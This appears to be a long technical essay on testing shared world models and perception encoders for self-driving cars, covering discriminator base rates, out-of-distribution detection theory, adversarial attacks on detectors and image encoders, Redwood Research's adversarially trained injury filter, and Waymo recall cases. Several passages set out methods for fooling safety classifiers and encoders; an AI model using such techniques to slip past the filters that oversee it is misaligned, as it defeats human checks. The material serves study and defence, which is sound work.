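If one output in 10,000 is invalid, a million outputs contain 100 invalid ones and 999,900 valid ones. A discriminator that flags 95 percent of invalid outputs and 1 percent of valid ones would flag 95 of the invalid outputs and 9,999 of the valid ones, so only about one flag in 106 would be correct.

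In general, if $\pi$ is the share of outputs that are invalid, $d$ the share of those that the discriminator flags, and $f$ the false alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{invalid}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Perfect detection would barely help. With $d=1$, one flag in 101 would be correct, because nearly all flags come from the valid outputs.

A labelling team might still find this discriminator useful, since checking about 10,000 frames instead of a million would uncover 95 of the 100 errors. In a car that makes ten predictions a second, it would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average, while real failures would occur about every 17 minutes. Engineers could make the car wait for several flags in a row before reacting, but this helps only if false alarms are brief and failures last.

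Repairing failures reduces the share of the discriminator's flags that are correct. If engineers repair nine-tenths of the failures, so that one output in 100,000 is invalid, only about one flag in 1,050 is correct.

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The table assumes that the scores of valid and invalid outputs follow two bell curves of equal width and that one output in 10,000 is invalid.

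| Failures caught | False alarm rate | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 0.005% | 1 in 2 |
| 95% | 1% | 1 in 106 |
| 99% | 5% | about 1 in 500 |
| 99.9% | 19% | about 1 in 1,900 |

Catching 99.9 percent of failures instead of 95 percent produces 19 times as many false alarms. Developers who want half of all flags to be correct must accept missing almost half of the failures.

### Failures unlike the training data

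These calculations treat the detection rate as fixed, but developers measure it on failures they already know, and new failures may look different. Many discriminators therefore treat unfamiliarity as a warning, as in anomaly detection. Theorists call the general task *out-of-distribution detection*.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study whether any algorithm can learn this task. Their paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extends their 2022 conference paper. They specify a set of detectors to choose from and a collection of possible situations, each with its own familiar data and outliers. They call the task learnable if a single algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest achievable error in every situation as the number of familiar examples grows.

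Let $R_{\text{in}}(h)$ be the share of familiar inputs that detector $h$ wrongly rejects, $R_{\text{out}}(h)$ the share of outliers that it wrongly accepts, and $\alpha$ the share of outliers among the inputs in use. When $\alpha$ is unknown, learning requires that

$$\inf_h\left[(1-\alpha)R_{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha R_{\text{out}}(h)\right]=(1-\alpha)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h).$$

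Here "inf" is the lowest error that any available detector can reach or approach. A detector that accepts everything has $R_{\text{in}}=0$, and one that rejects everything has $R_{\text{out}}=0$, so if both are available, the right side is zero. But if some foggy scenes occur both in the familiar data and among the outliers, no single detector can avoid both errors, and the left side is above zero. The best treatment of fog depends on how many outliers will be foggy, and familiar examples contain no information about that.

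Fang and colleagues then suppose that familiar inputs and outliers never overlap. Even then, with standard feed-forward networks, no algorithm can learn the task in every such situation unless the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but there are $256^{1000}$ possible grey images of just 1,000 pixels, so this exception has little practical use. They also find narrower collections of situations in which the task is learnable, and conclude that developers should design different algorithms for different circumstances instead of expecting one to work everywhere.

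*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) replies with more positive results. It confirms that a lack of overlap between familiar inputs and outliers is not enough to make detection learnable, even with no restriction on the detectors and no fixed limit on the number of examples, because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many situations. But detection becomes learnable if every outlier lies more than some known distance $\tau$ from all familiar inputs. The detector can then accept exactly those inputs within $\tau$ of a training example. It never accepts an outlier, and it rejects fewer familiar inputs as examples accumulate. Detection is also learnable when the two groups do not overlap and either the familiar data or the outliers have a sufficiently smooth density.

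The gap is plausible for an elephant on a motorway but less so for a faulty prediction, because a lorry that overlaps a crash barrier by ten centimetres looks almost the same as one that just misses it. A rule that accepts everything near a valid example will also accept the overlapping lorry unless $\tau$ is very small, and a small $\tau$ requires many more examples.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to worry about the benchmarks. The detectors it tested treated the small photographs in CIFAR-10 as familiar and had to recognise images of house numbers as outliers. Several scored nearly perfectly on the usual test images.

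The researchers then searched for house numbers that each detector would misclassify as familiar photographs. One search rotated, moved, resized and slanted existing images, another changed their colours, and a third used a generative network to produce new ones. Each search was a random walk of 2,000 steps that favoured images with a low outlier score and used no other information about the detector. The table shows the AUROC for four detectors when the outliers are the worst images from 5,000 walks.

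| Detector | Usual test images | Rotated, moved or reshaped | Recoloured | Newly generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI, which combines several scores from self-supervised features | 0.998 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |
| Outlier Exposure, a classifier trained to be unsure about extra outliers | 0.997 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
| SNGP, a network designed to preserve distances between inputs | 0.994 | 0.761 | 0.892 | 0.488 |
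| Mahalanobis distance, measured in a classifier's internal features | 0.993 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 |

These detectors perform almost equally well on the usual images. The search found a generated house number that SNGP scored as more typical than all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs. CSI performed best here, but its AUROC fell to 0.484 when the generated outliers were faces. These are worst cases, so they do not show how often the detectors would fail on unselected images.

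Training the detectors against one kind of search did not always protect them against another. Several had been trained to resist small pixel changes, and some of these still did badly on rotated or reshaped images.

### Attackers who adapt

Detectors of manipulated inputs have repeatedly failed against attackers who adapted to them. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a mathematical reason to doubt claims that detecting such inputs is much easier than classifying them correctly.

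His detector is an image classifier that can also answer "reject". It is robust on an image $x$ up to distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within that distance. Tramèr proved that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and is just as reliable against changes of up to $\epsilon/2$. Given a possibly altered image $\hat x$, the new classifier works like this:

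1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search the images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and use its label.

Suppose the attacker moved the original image $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$. The search in step 2 will find at least one acceptable image, because $x$ itself is in range and the detector accepts it. Whichever image $x'$ the search finds, its distance from the original satisfies

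$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le\frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon.$$

The detector is robust up to $\epsilon$, so any image it accepts within that distance must have the right label. The same reasoning applies to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed accuracy of 75 percent against changes of size 2.9, counting rejected attacks as successes. By the theorem, that result implied a classifier with 75 percent accuracy against changes of size 1.45, but the best classifier at the time reached only 30 percent. For 12 of the 14 detectors he examined, the claims implied a classifier far better than any that researchers had built. Most of the developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks.

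The theorem does not prove that robust detection is impossible or slow. Step 2 may require an impractically long search, so a fast detector yields only a slow classifier. A good detector would be less surprising if robust classification only lacked enough computation. Tramèr thinks that explanation is unlikely for ordinary images, where the evidence points to a shortage of training data, and his construction needs no extra data.

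*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) constructs an artificial task for which a robust classifier exists but is computationally hard to learn, given a standard assumption from cryptography. Tramèr's theorem leaves open whether a fast detector could exist for such a task.

The theorem also covers only classification, where each image has one correct label, whereas a world model can have many valid outputs for the same input. Later theory suggests this difference matters. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) considers an attacker and a defender with different amounts of computing power. An attack succeeds if the defender answers most of the attacker's inputs wrongly and flags them about as often as it flags ordinary inputs.

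For every learnable classification task, there is provably an attack of size about $S$ that beats every defender much smaller than $\sqrt S$, a defence of size about $S$ that withstands every attacker much smaller than $\sqrt S$, or both. Size means the number of elementary computing steps, so if $S$ is a trillion, the opponents have well under a million steps.

They constructed an exception among tasks with many valid answers. It has neither a universal attack nor a fixed defence when the gap is slightly less than quadratic, but a defender can succeed by computing further after receiving the attacker's input. A revised version of *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites a related proof by Gluch and Goldwasser that, for some generative tasks, detecting a harmful input is strictly harder than using extra computation to correct the output.

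These results depend on tasks designed to produce them, the first using elaborate cryptography, and nobody has shown that driving resembles those tasks. But the results undermine the assumption that flagging a bad prediction must be easier than making a better one. Developers with spare computing power could run experiments to compare using it to flag bad predictions with using it to make better ones.

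### Shared blind spots

Suppose adversarial search misses 10 percent of a module's failures and the discriminator also misses 10 percent. If their misses are independent, 1 percent of the failures escape both. If they miss exactly the same failures, 10 percent escape, and the discriminator adds nothing. In general, the share that escapes is

$$0.1\times0.1+\rho\times0.1\times0.9=0.01+0.09\rho,$$

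where $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses. A correlation of 0.3 is enough to raise the share from 1 percent to 3.7 percent. If the module initially fails on one input in 10,000, the rate of unnoticed failures rises from one in a million to one in 270,000.

The two methods can often miss the same failures even when they have nothing in common, because some failures are harder to notice than others. Suppose each method misses 2 percent of an easy half of the failures and 18 percent of a hard half, or 10 percent overall. If their misses are independent within each half, both methods miss 1.64 percent of all failures, compared with 1 percent if their misses were independent overall.

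Developers cannot easily measure this overlap. They need the discriminator's detection rate on failures the search missed, but they have no list of those failures. Testing on failures the search found may overestimate this rate. Failures found another way, such as through ordinary use or a different search method, make a better test set as long as nobody used them to train the discriminator.

The arithmetic supports Drexler's call for many independent testers if they have different weaknesses, because each new tester may then notice failures the others missed.

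Systems trained in similar ways on similar data tend to acquire the same weaknesses. An input designed to fool one image classifier often fools others, and researchers later found the same with attacks on language models. In experiments by Yoon and colleagues, outliers that fooled one detector were more likely to fool others of a similar design. Two detectors that work in different ways, Outlier Exposure and CSI, could recognise each other's worst cases. Five detectors of one design may therefore catch fewer failures than two of different designs.

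Using detectors with different designs does not always help. Some detectors in that study also accepted outliers that the search had found by attacking quite different detectors. The theorem by Gluch and colleagues gives a more general result for classification. Where no defence exists, a single attack defeats every defender below the size limit, whatever its design. The attack also defeats a panel of defenders if their combined size is below the limit.

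The shared perception module is a source of correlated errors. Suppose the driving company builds its discriminator on the same encoder as its world model to save computation. If the encoder fails to represent the pedestrian beside the red van, the world model predicts an empty road, and the discriminator has no information that she was there. A discriminator with its own encoder and a different sensor would be more likely to catch the error, but the company would save less computation.

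### Redwood Research's injury filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a language-model experiment that combined adversarial search and a discriminator in one system. A generator read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. The system was never supposed to add a physical injury, which stood in for a catastrophic action by a future AI. The discriminator, a classifier, scored each continuation for injury, and if the score was too high, the system discarded the sentence and generated another.

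The team wrote down what counted as an injury, but no program could reliably apply that definition to a story, so human contractors were the test oracle. The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled examples. The team then attacked it in three ways and retrained it on what they found:

1. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased these passages, and contractors checked the versions that still got through.
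3. Contractors rewrote injurious passages with a tool that highlighted influential words and listed substitutes by how far they lowered the classifier's score.

The retrained classifier was harder to fool. Contractors using the tool took 26 minutes on average to find a failure, up from 13 with the original classifier. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. One passage that got past the original classifier implied that a character had lost a hand. Successful attacks on the retrained classifier tended to be less blatant, though one researcher made this judgement from ten examples per classifier.

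On ordinary inputs, retraining made no measurable difference. Of 100,033 new examples, 2,447 contained an injury, and the original and final classifiers each missed two. Each therefore detected 99.9 percent of the injuries, far above the 90 percent in the argument for shared modules, but the strict threshold also rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations. Only about one rejection in eleven was correct, even though injuries were much more common here than one in 10,000.

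False alarms do little harm in this task because a story can continue in many acceptable ways. People preferred the filtered continuations to unfiltered ones 49.4 percent of the time, where 50 percent means no loss of quality. A planner might similarly discard a flagged manoeuvre and consider another, but a perception module cannot do this because it has to describe the one scene in front of the car.

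In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler, the lead author, told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". The team had hoped for much greater reliability. Ziegler thought that the contractors had relied on a few similar strategies and that other attacks would probably still work. When the researchers tried different strategies against the classifiers, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had, which supports Drexler's case for varied testers. Passages that fooled the final classifier also worked nearly as well on its predecessors, which shows that related systems can share weaknesses.

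Ziegler also explained why a low miss rate can be misleading when a system keeps trying until the filter accepts something. Let $v$ be the share of continuations of a given prompt that contain an injury. With a miss rate of 0.1 percent and a false alarm rate of 25 percent, the chance that the accepted sentence contains an injury is

$$\frac{0.001v}{0.001v+0.75(1-v)}.$$

If 2.4 percent of the continuations are injurious, about 1 in 30,000 of those the filter accepts will be injurious. If 95 percent are, the rate rises to 1 in 40, because the filter has many chances to make a mistake before an acceptable continuation comes along. A planner that keeps requesting predictions until the discriminator accepts one has the same problem in scenes where the world model is nearly always wrong.

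Ziegler regretted the broad definition of injury, which led to many ambiguous cases. He would rather define a narrow set of true catastrophes and train the classifier to reject a wider set of cases around it, to leave a margin for error. For a driving model, the catastrophe might be a missed pedestrian in the car's path, and the discriminator would learn to flag any doubtful object near that path.

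More recent experiments have studied the effect of computation during use instead of further training on failures. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zaremba and colleagues in which language models became more robust to attack when they used more computation to reason about an input.

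## How the workload changes which failures occur

The first premise of the argument for shared modules is that varied use exposes faults. But a workload exposes a fault only if one of its inputs triggers the fault and somebody notices the result. The workload also determines which errors matter and whether the module's output affects its later inputs. The driving company's four workloads differ in all these respects.

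| Workload | Most common inputs | Errors that matter most | Effect of the output on later inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling recordings | Ordinary traffic, with the actions that drivers really took | Errors that recur, because later models learn them | None within a recording |
| Simulating traffic | Rare scenes, and whatever the car under test does | Road users who react as real ones would not | Each predicted moment is the starting point for the next |
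| Planning manoeuvres | Candidate manoeuvres, most of which the car never carries out | Dangerous manoeuvres that look safe | Predictions determine which manoeuvres the planner tries next, and the car's movement changes what its sensors detect |
| Raising alarms | The car's current path, which is nearly always safe | Missed hazards and needless stops | None unless an alarm makes the car brake |

Suppose the world model underestimates stopping distances on wet roads by 10 percent. The error does little harm to labelling, because the labelling team can see in the recording where each car stopped. In the simulator, cars stop in time when real ones would have collided, so the driving policy under test looks safer than it is. The planner leaves too small a gap, and the alarm sounds late. If the model overestimated the distances by 10 percent, its average error would be the same size, but the planner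 would merely be too cautious.

The labelling team is the most likely to notice such an error because it has recordings of what happened next, but those recordings show mostly ordinary driving. The planner evaluates a much wider range of manoeuvres, but the car can check only the prediction for the one it carries out. Planning may therefore trigger the most faults even though people notice the fewest there.

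### Averages across workloads

If workload $i$ supplies a share $w_i$ of all inputs and fails on a share $r_i$ of them, the overall failure rate is

$$r=\sum_i w_i r_i.$$

If a workload supplies 0.1 percent of a module's inputs and the module fails on half of them, the workload adds $0.001\times0.5=0.0005$, or 0.05 percentage points, to the overall failure rate. If the module also fails on one in 10,000 of the other inputs, the overall rate is about 0.06 percent. Developers who require a rate below 0.1 percent would approve the module, even though about five out of six failures come from the small workload.

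The overall failure rate can fall while one workload's rate rises sharply. Suppose a workload makes up 0.1 percent of inputs, and retraining raises its failure rate from zero to 50 percent while halving the rate on all other inputs from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. The overall rate falls from 0.20 to 0.15 percent. Inspecting random outputs may also miss the problem, since a sample of 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of containing none from that workload. Developers need a separate sample and a separate failure rate for each workload.

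### Plans that exploit the model's errors

A planner searches for the actions with the best predicted result. A prediction can look good because the plan is good or because the world model is wrong about it. Suppose many candidate plans all have a true cost of 10, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest predicted cost is typically about 8.5 among ten plans and about 6.8 among 1,000, so the longer search has only found a larger error. If the model makes its largest errors on bad plans, the planner will also choose a worse plan when it searches longer.

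In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this effect in three published world models that predict representations instead of pixels. In the Wall task, an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. The planner used the cross-entropy method for 30 iterations, drawing 300 action sequences and keeping the best 30 each time. For each of 148 problems, Tian and colleagues ran the plan in the simulator after every iteration.

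With DINO-WM as the world model, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations and fell to 0.39 after 30, although the predicted cost kept falling. With 60 iterations, the success rate fell to 0.28. At iteration 10, 85 percent of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By iteration 20, only 44 percent did, so the planner was choosing candidates mostly based on the model's errors.

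Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal and it does not. They measure how often a search abandons a working plan for a failing one:

$$\text{adversarial rate}=\frac{\text{problems solved after some iteration but failed by the final plan}}{\text{problems solved after some iteration}}.$$

On the Wall task, the search solved 122 problems at some point, but its final plan failed on 64 of them (52 percent). This failure rate was between 14 and 68 percent for seven of the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, and at most 8 percent for the other six. DINO-WM had a rate of zero on two other tasks with the same type of planner, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

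Tian and colleagues traced the problem on Wall to the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model learned both, and it predicted only half of the agent's actual change in position, so the planner favoured actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out data looked normal because those data contained the same mistake. Retraining the model on corrected positions raised the success rate from 0.39 to 0.82 and lowered the adversarial rate to 5 percent.

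This case supports the first premise in one respect, because planning exposed a fault that a test on recordings had missed. But Tian and colleagues had to execute the plans to find it. That was safe in a simulator, but a car cannot safely try 30 successive plans on a road to see which fail.

The fault was also hard to detect from the predictions. Scores based only on predicted states or costs separated failing plans from working ones with an AUROC of at most 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. The search had already selected predictions that looked like success, and nearly all the predicted end states of failing plans were as close to the training data as real images. A discriminator that performs well on ordinary predictions may therefore perform much worse on those a planner has selected.

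This may also explain why Shi and colleagues found that a planner lost about as much progress in randomly chosen scenes as in scenes with large prediction errors. The choice of scene matters less if a planner can start almost anywhere and find actions that the model evaluates incorrectly.

### Reading the actions back

Retraining requires knowing what is wrong. Tian and colleagues also devised a repair for the planner that leaves the world model unchanged. Their round-trip check compares the planned actions with the movement that the model predicts. (It is unrelated to the round-trip residual of Hansen and Wang, which decodes and re-encodes an image.)

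1. Train a small network on real recordings to infer, from two successive states, what the agent did between them.
2. Let the world model predict the states that would result from a candidate plan.
3. Use the network to infer the actions from those predicted states.
4. Add a penalty to the plan's predicted cost if the inferred actions differ from the planned ones.

The world models in the study predict one state for every block of five actions. Different blocks can lead to the same state, just as going left then up ends in the same place as going up then left, so the network infers only the sum of the five actions. In TwoRoom, another navigation task, it accounted for 96 percent of the variation in these sums, but a similar network predicted the individual actions no better than always guessing their average would.

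If $g$ is the network, $\hat z_t$ a predicted state, $s(a_t)$ the sum of the actions in block $t$, and $H$ the number of blocks, the mismatch is

$$r(a)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\lVert g(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1})-s(a_t)\rVert^2.$$

The planner then minimises $\hat c(a)+\lambda r(a)$, where $\hat c$ is the predicted cost and $\lambda$ weights the mismatch penalty $r$. Suppose a failing plan has a predicted cost of 1 and a mismatch of 5, and a working plan has a predicted cost of 3 and a mismatch of 1. Without the penalty, the planner chooses the failing plan. With any $\lambda$ above 0.5, it chooses the working one.

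The table gives the cross-entropy planner's success rates with and without replanning. When the agent replans, it stops to plan again from its new position instead of carrying out one complete plan.

| Task | One plan | One plan, with check | Replanning | Replanning, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Cube | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

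The check lowered the adversarial rate on Wall from 52 to 10 percent and added at most 3.1 percent to planning time. Simpler remedies helped less on that task. Stopping the search early gave a success rate of 56 percent, keeping every action within the range of the training data gave 52 percent, and penalising plans on which five versions of the model disagreed gave 61 percent.

Alrasheed and colleagues had found a similar comparison of actions useless for flagging bad predictions. The planner can work with a weaker signal, because the penalty only has to be larger, on the whole, for bad plans than for good plans to the same goal. The planner also searches among unusual actions, where mismatches are probably larger.

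Tian and colleagues report limits to the check. On Wall, replanning already avoided most of the damage because the standard procedure stops each search after ten iterations. The check is also less suited to tasks in which the effects of successive actions don't add up. On Reacher, where an arm moves by applying torque to its joints, success rose only from 0.37 to 0.41.

The check did not significantly improve the six planners with low adversarial rates, and the measured success rate fell for five of them, in one case from 0.67 to 0.52. Tian and colleagues advise leaving such planners as they are, so developers should measure the adversarial rate for each job before adding the check.

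### One altered image, several failed tasks

The driving company's four workloads all depend on one perception module, so an input that disrupts it can affect all of them. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, attacked image encoders without using any information about the tasks that depended on them. If $f$ is the encoder, $x$ the original image and $\mu$ the average representation of many images, the attack looks for an altered image $x_a$ that solves

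$$\min_{x_a}\ \cos\left(f(x_a)-\mu,\ f(x)-\mu\right),$$

with a limit on how much the pixels may change. The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The search used 50 steps of projected gradient descent, and the typical change to a pixel was about 1 percent of the brightness range.

The main test used a small version of DINOv2, Meta's image encoder, with its weights frozen. One network on top of it named the objects in a photograph, and another did segmentation, assigning every pixel to an object class. Both tasks are scored out of 100.

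| Images | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Attack on the encoder | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| Attack on the classification network | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Attack on the segmentation network | 40.6 | 9.2 |
| JPEG compression | 95.8 | 81.2 |
| Reduced to 98 × 98 pixels | 88.5 | 61.3 |

The attack on the encoder did nearly as much damage to each task as an attack designed for that task. The attack on segmentation was less general, as classification still worked on about 41 percent of the images. Ordinary changes can also affect two tasks unequally. Shrinking the image lowered the classification score by 8 points and the segmentation score by 20, probably because finding the outlines of objects depends more on fine detail.

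The same method worked on other tasks and encoders. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked DINOv2 as it searched for pictures of the same building, its score on easy searches fell from 82.1 to 0.6. They also attacked SigLIP, the encoder inside PaliGemma, a Google model that answers questions about images. PaliGemma's accuracy fell from 95.9 to 76.0 percent on yes-or-no questions, and from 76.9 to 41.6 percent on questions with neither a yes-or-no nor a numerical answer. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025), which studied other attacks on such encoders, found that the damage to each task depends on which part of the encoder's attention layers the attack targets.

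World models have the same problem. In the Dreamer agents that Zhang and colleagues tested, the choice of action, the estimate of future reward and the forecast all depend on one encoder, so an altered image can affect all three.

These attacks require the encoder's weights, which are public for DINOv2 and SigLIP but not for a private driving model. Pulfer and colleagues add that resizing or flipping the altered image can defeat the attack, which limits the danger in practice. Their results do not measure how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

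### Repairing a shared encoder

If one fault can damage several tasks, repairing it might help them all. *LiDAR-Anchored Collaborative Distillation for Robust 2D Representations* (2026) gives some support for this. After retraining with the help of lidar data, DINOv2 did better than the original encoder at both segmentation and estimating distances in driving scenes. But the task networks were trained separately on each encoder, so the experiment does not establish that a planner trained on the old encoder would improve if engineers replaced only the encoder.

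*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six encoders from OpenAI and Meta with nine kinds of ordinary change, such as compression and altered brightness. The encoders were generally not robust, and the changes reduced performance on tasks that used the encoders. Training an encoder further made it more robust without making it less useful. But in the study by Pulfer and colleagues, compression and doubled brightness had almost no effect on either task. The results may differ partly because a representation can shift in ways that affect some tasks and not others.

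Vulnerability to attacks is harder to repair in this way. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) aims to train one encoder that resists attacks across many tasks without further training for each. *Dithering Defense* (2026) explains that making PaliGemma's frozen encoder robust through adversarial training requires retraining the whole model, including the language part. The paper therefore alters the incoming image instead, by reducing the number of colour levels and spreading the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels.

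Another option is to adapt the encoder separately to each task. Pulfer and colleagues made altered images with the public version of DINOv2 and tested them on versions they had trained further. Accuracy on these images was 0.2 percent with the unchanged encoder and 10.4 percent after low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights and adds a small number of new ones. After they retrained all the weights, it was 92.4 percent. The retrained encoder no longer shared the weakness the attack used, though an attacker with its weights could search for a new one.

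### Waymo's common software

Waymo's deployed system resembles the driving example. Waymo adapts one foundation model into its Driver, Simulator and Critic, and describes how the three improve each other. The Critic flags poor driving in recordings from the road. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains the Driver on them, tests the result in the Simulator, and uses the Critic again to confirm the fix. The new version goes into the cars only if it passes a separate safety review.

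In the same account, Waymo claims more than a tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. It also told Axios that its simulator is the most realistic yet, based on internal benchmarks (*Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, 2026). Its rival Waabi measured its own simulator's realism at 99.7 percent.

Waymo presents the Critic as a way to keep the Driver from "grading its own homework". The Critic offers less protection if it and the Driver inherit the same fault from the foundation model. No one outside the company appears to have published a test of whether they do.

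Recall filings contain more specific evidence. Waymo writes its own filings, but the law requires it to report defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why its cars stopped for school buses and then drove past while the buses' red lights were still flashing.

Waymo's cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In a software release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. The new predictions caused the previously working feature to fail by sometimes classifying the car as blocking the bus and needing to move.

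All 3,067 cars with the software had the defect. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, and the company finished updating every car 56 days later, on 17 November. By then the cars had received 12 traffic citations for this behaviour, though there had been no collisions. Drexler's bound of $1/N$ assumes that engineers repair an error before other cars encounter it, which did not happen here.

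The repair reached the whole fleet within 12 days of the first update, but it may not have solved the problem. Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later, NHTSA began investigating whether the repair was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

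In a second, similar case, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction on 18 May 2026, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). If every car runs the same software, the seven errors are not independent. Waymo updated all its driverless cars by 29 June.

But in November, California barred Waymo from freeways after its cars again entered construction zones, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on a new remedy. The public record does not show whether the first repair failed or the later cases had a different cause.

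Better perception would not have prevented every fault. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars (Fox Business, *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, 2026) in spring 2026 because they might enter flooded lanes on faster roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the cars could detect the water and slow down but fail to stop. A test of the perception module alone might have counted these detections as successes.

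These cases are direct evidence of how failures occur when many cars share software and when one component depends on another's predictions. They are weaker evidence of how failures occur when one model serves several functions, because Waymo has not linked any of the faults to the foundation model or said whether the Simulator and Critic had them too.

### One repair or one fault for everyone

Suppose each new module has a 1 percent chance of a serious fault. If the driving company trains a separate module for each of its four jobs, the chance that faults affect all four jobs is one in 100 million, assuming the faults are independent. If the jobs share one module, the chance is one in 100. The average number of affected jobs is 0.04 in both cases, so sharing makes faults rarer, but each fault affects all four jobs.

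Sharing a module is an advantage because people find its faults sooner. Suppose a faulty module is equally likely to be exposed on any day, and one job takes 40 days on average to expose it. Four jobs that share the module will then take 10 days on average. If a repair takes another five days, the four jobs together spend 60 days running a faulty module, compared with 180 days if each job has its own faulty module. If a repair takes 100 days, the totals are 440 and 560, so sharing reduces the total by about a fifth instead of two thirds. The advantage disappears if the repair does not work, or if it breaks another job, as Waymo's new prediction method did.

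Sharing is most useful when one job has a good way to check whether outputs are correct and another does not. The labelling team can compare predictions with recordings and find an error that would have gone unnoticed in the planner, if its recordings include a situation where the error occurs.

Sharing a model is most dangerous when one job is meant to protect against failures in another. The alarm is supposed to warn of hazards the planner has missed. If both use the same model, they may miss the same hazards, just as a discriminator built on the shared encoder can miss the world model's errors. So the company has good reason to share a model between labelling and planning, but give the alarm its own model and, if possible, a different sensor.

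Engineers can also release an update to one workload at a time. This limits the damage from a new fault, but the other workloads keep any old fault longer. If each workload has its own adapted copy of the model, as at Waymo, a repair to the original reaches a copy only after engineers adapt and test that copy again.

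## Measuring how much has been tested

If a search ends without finding a new failure, either few failures remain or the tests never reached them. To judge which is more likely, developers need to know how much they have tested. *Coverage* is the share of a stated set of situations that the tests have reached. If $S$ is the set and $T$ contains every situation that occurred in a test, then

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|T\cap S|}{|S|}.$$

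Suppose the driving company lists four road conditions (dry or wet, by day or by night) and tests its world model in all of them. Coverage is 100 percent. If an engineer adds snow by day and snow by night to the list, coverage falls to 67 percent, although neither the model nor the tests have changed. A situation counts as reached after a single test, whether or not the model's output was valid.

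High coverage is also a different goal from finding failures. With 64 queries, BASINLENS tested only about 0.5 percent of the 12,016 valid starting conditions in PushT, yet it found a severe failure in more than half of its searches. Those conditions came from a grid with only five values for each coordinate, so testing all of them would still have missed every position in between.

### Combinations of conditions

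Engineers usually describe a driving scene by several conditions, such as weather, light, road type and speed. With ten conditions and five values for each, there are $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$ combinations. At one minute per simulated test, running them all would take more than 18 years.

*Pairwise testing* has a smaller target: every value of each condition must occur at least once with every value of every other condition. There are 45 pairs of conditions and 25 pairs of values for each, which makes 1,125 pairs in total. Any two conditions need at least 25 tests, and 45 tests are enough for all ten:

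1. Number the conditions from 0 to 9 and their values from 0 to 4. Create one test for each choice of two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 4. In that test, give condition $i$, for $i$ from 0 to 4, the remainder of $a+ib$ after division by 5. These 25 tests contain every pair of values for the first five conditions.
2. In the same tests, let conditions 5 to 9 copy conditions 0 to 4. The only missing pairs are those in which a condition and its copy have different values.
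3. Add 20 tests in which conditions 0 to 4 all take one value and conditions 5 to 9 all take another.
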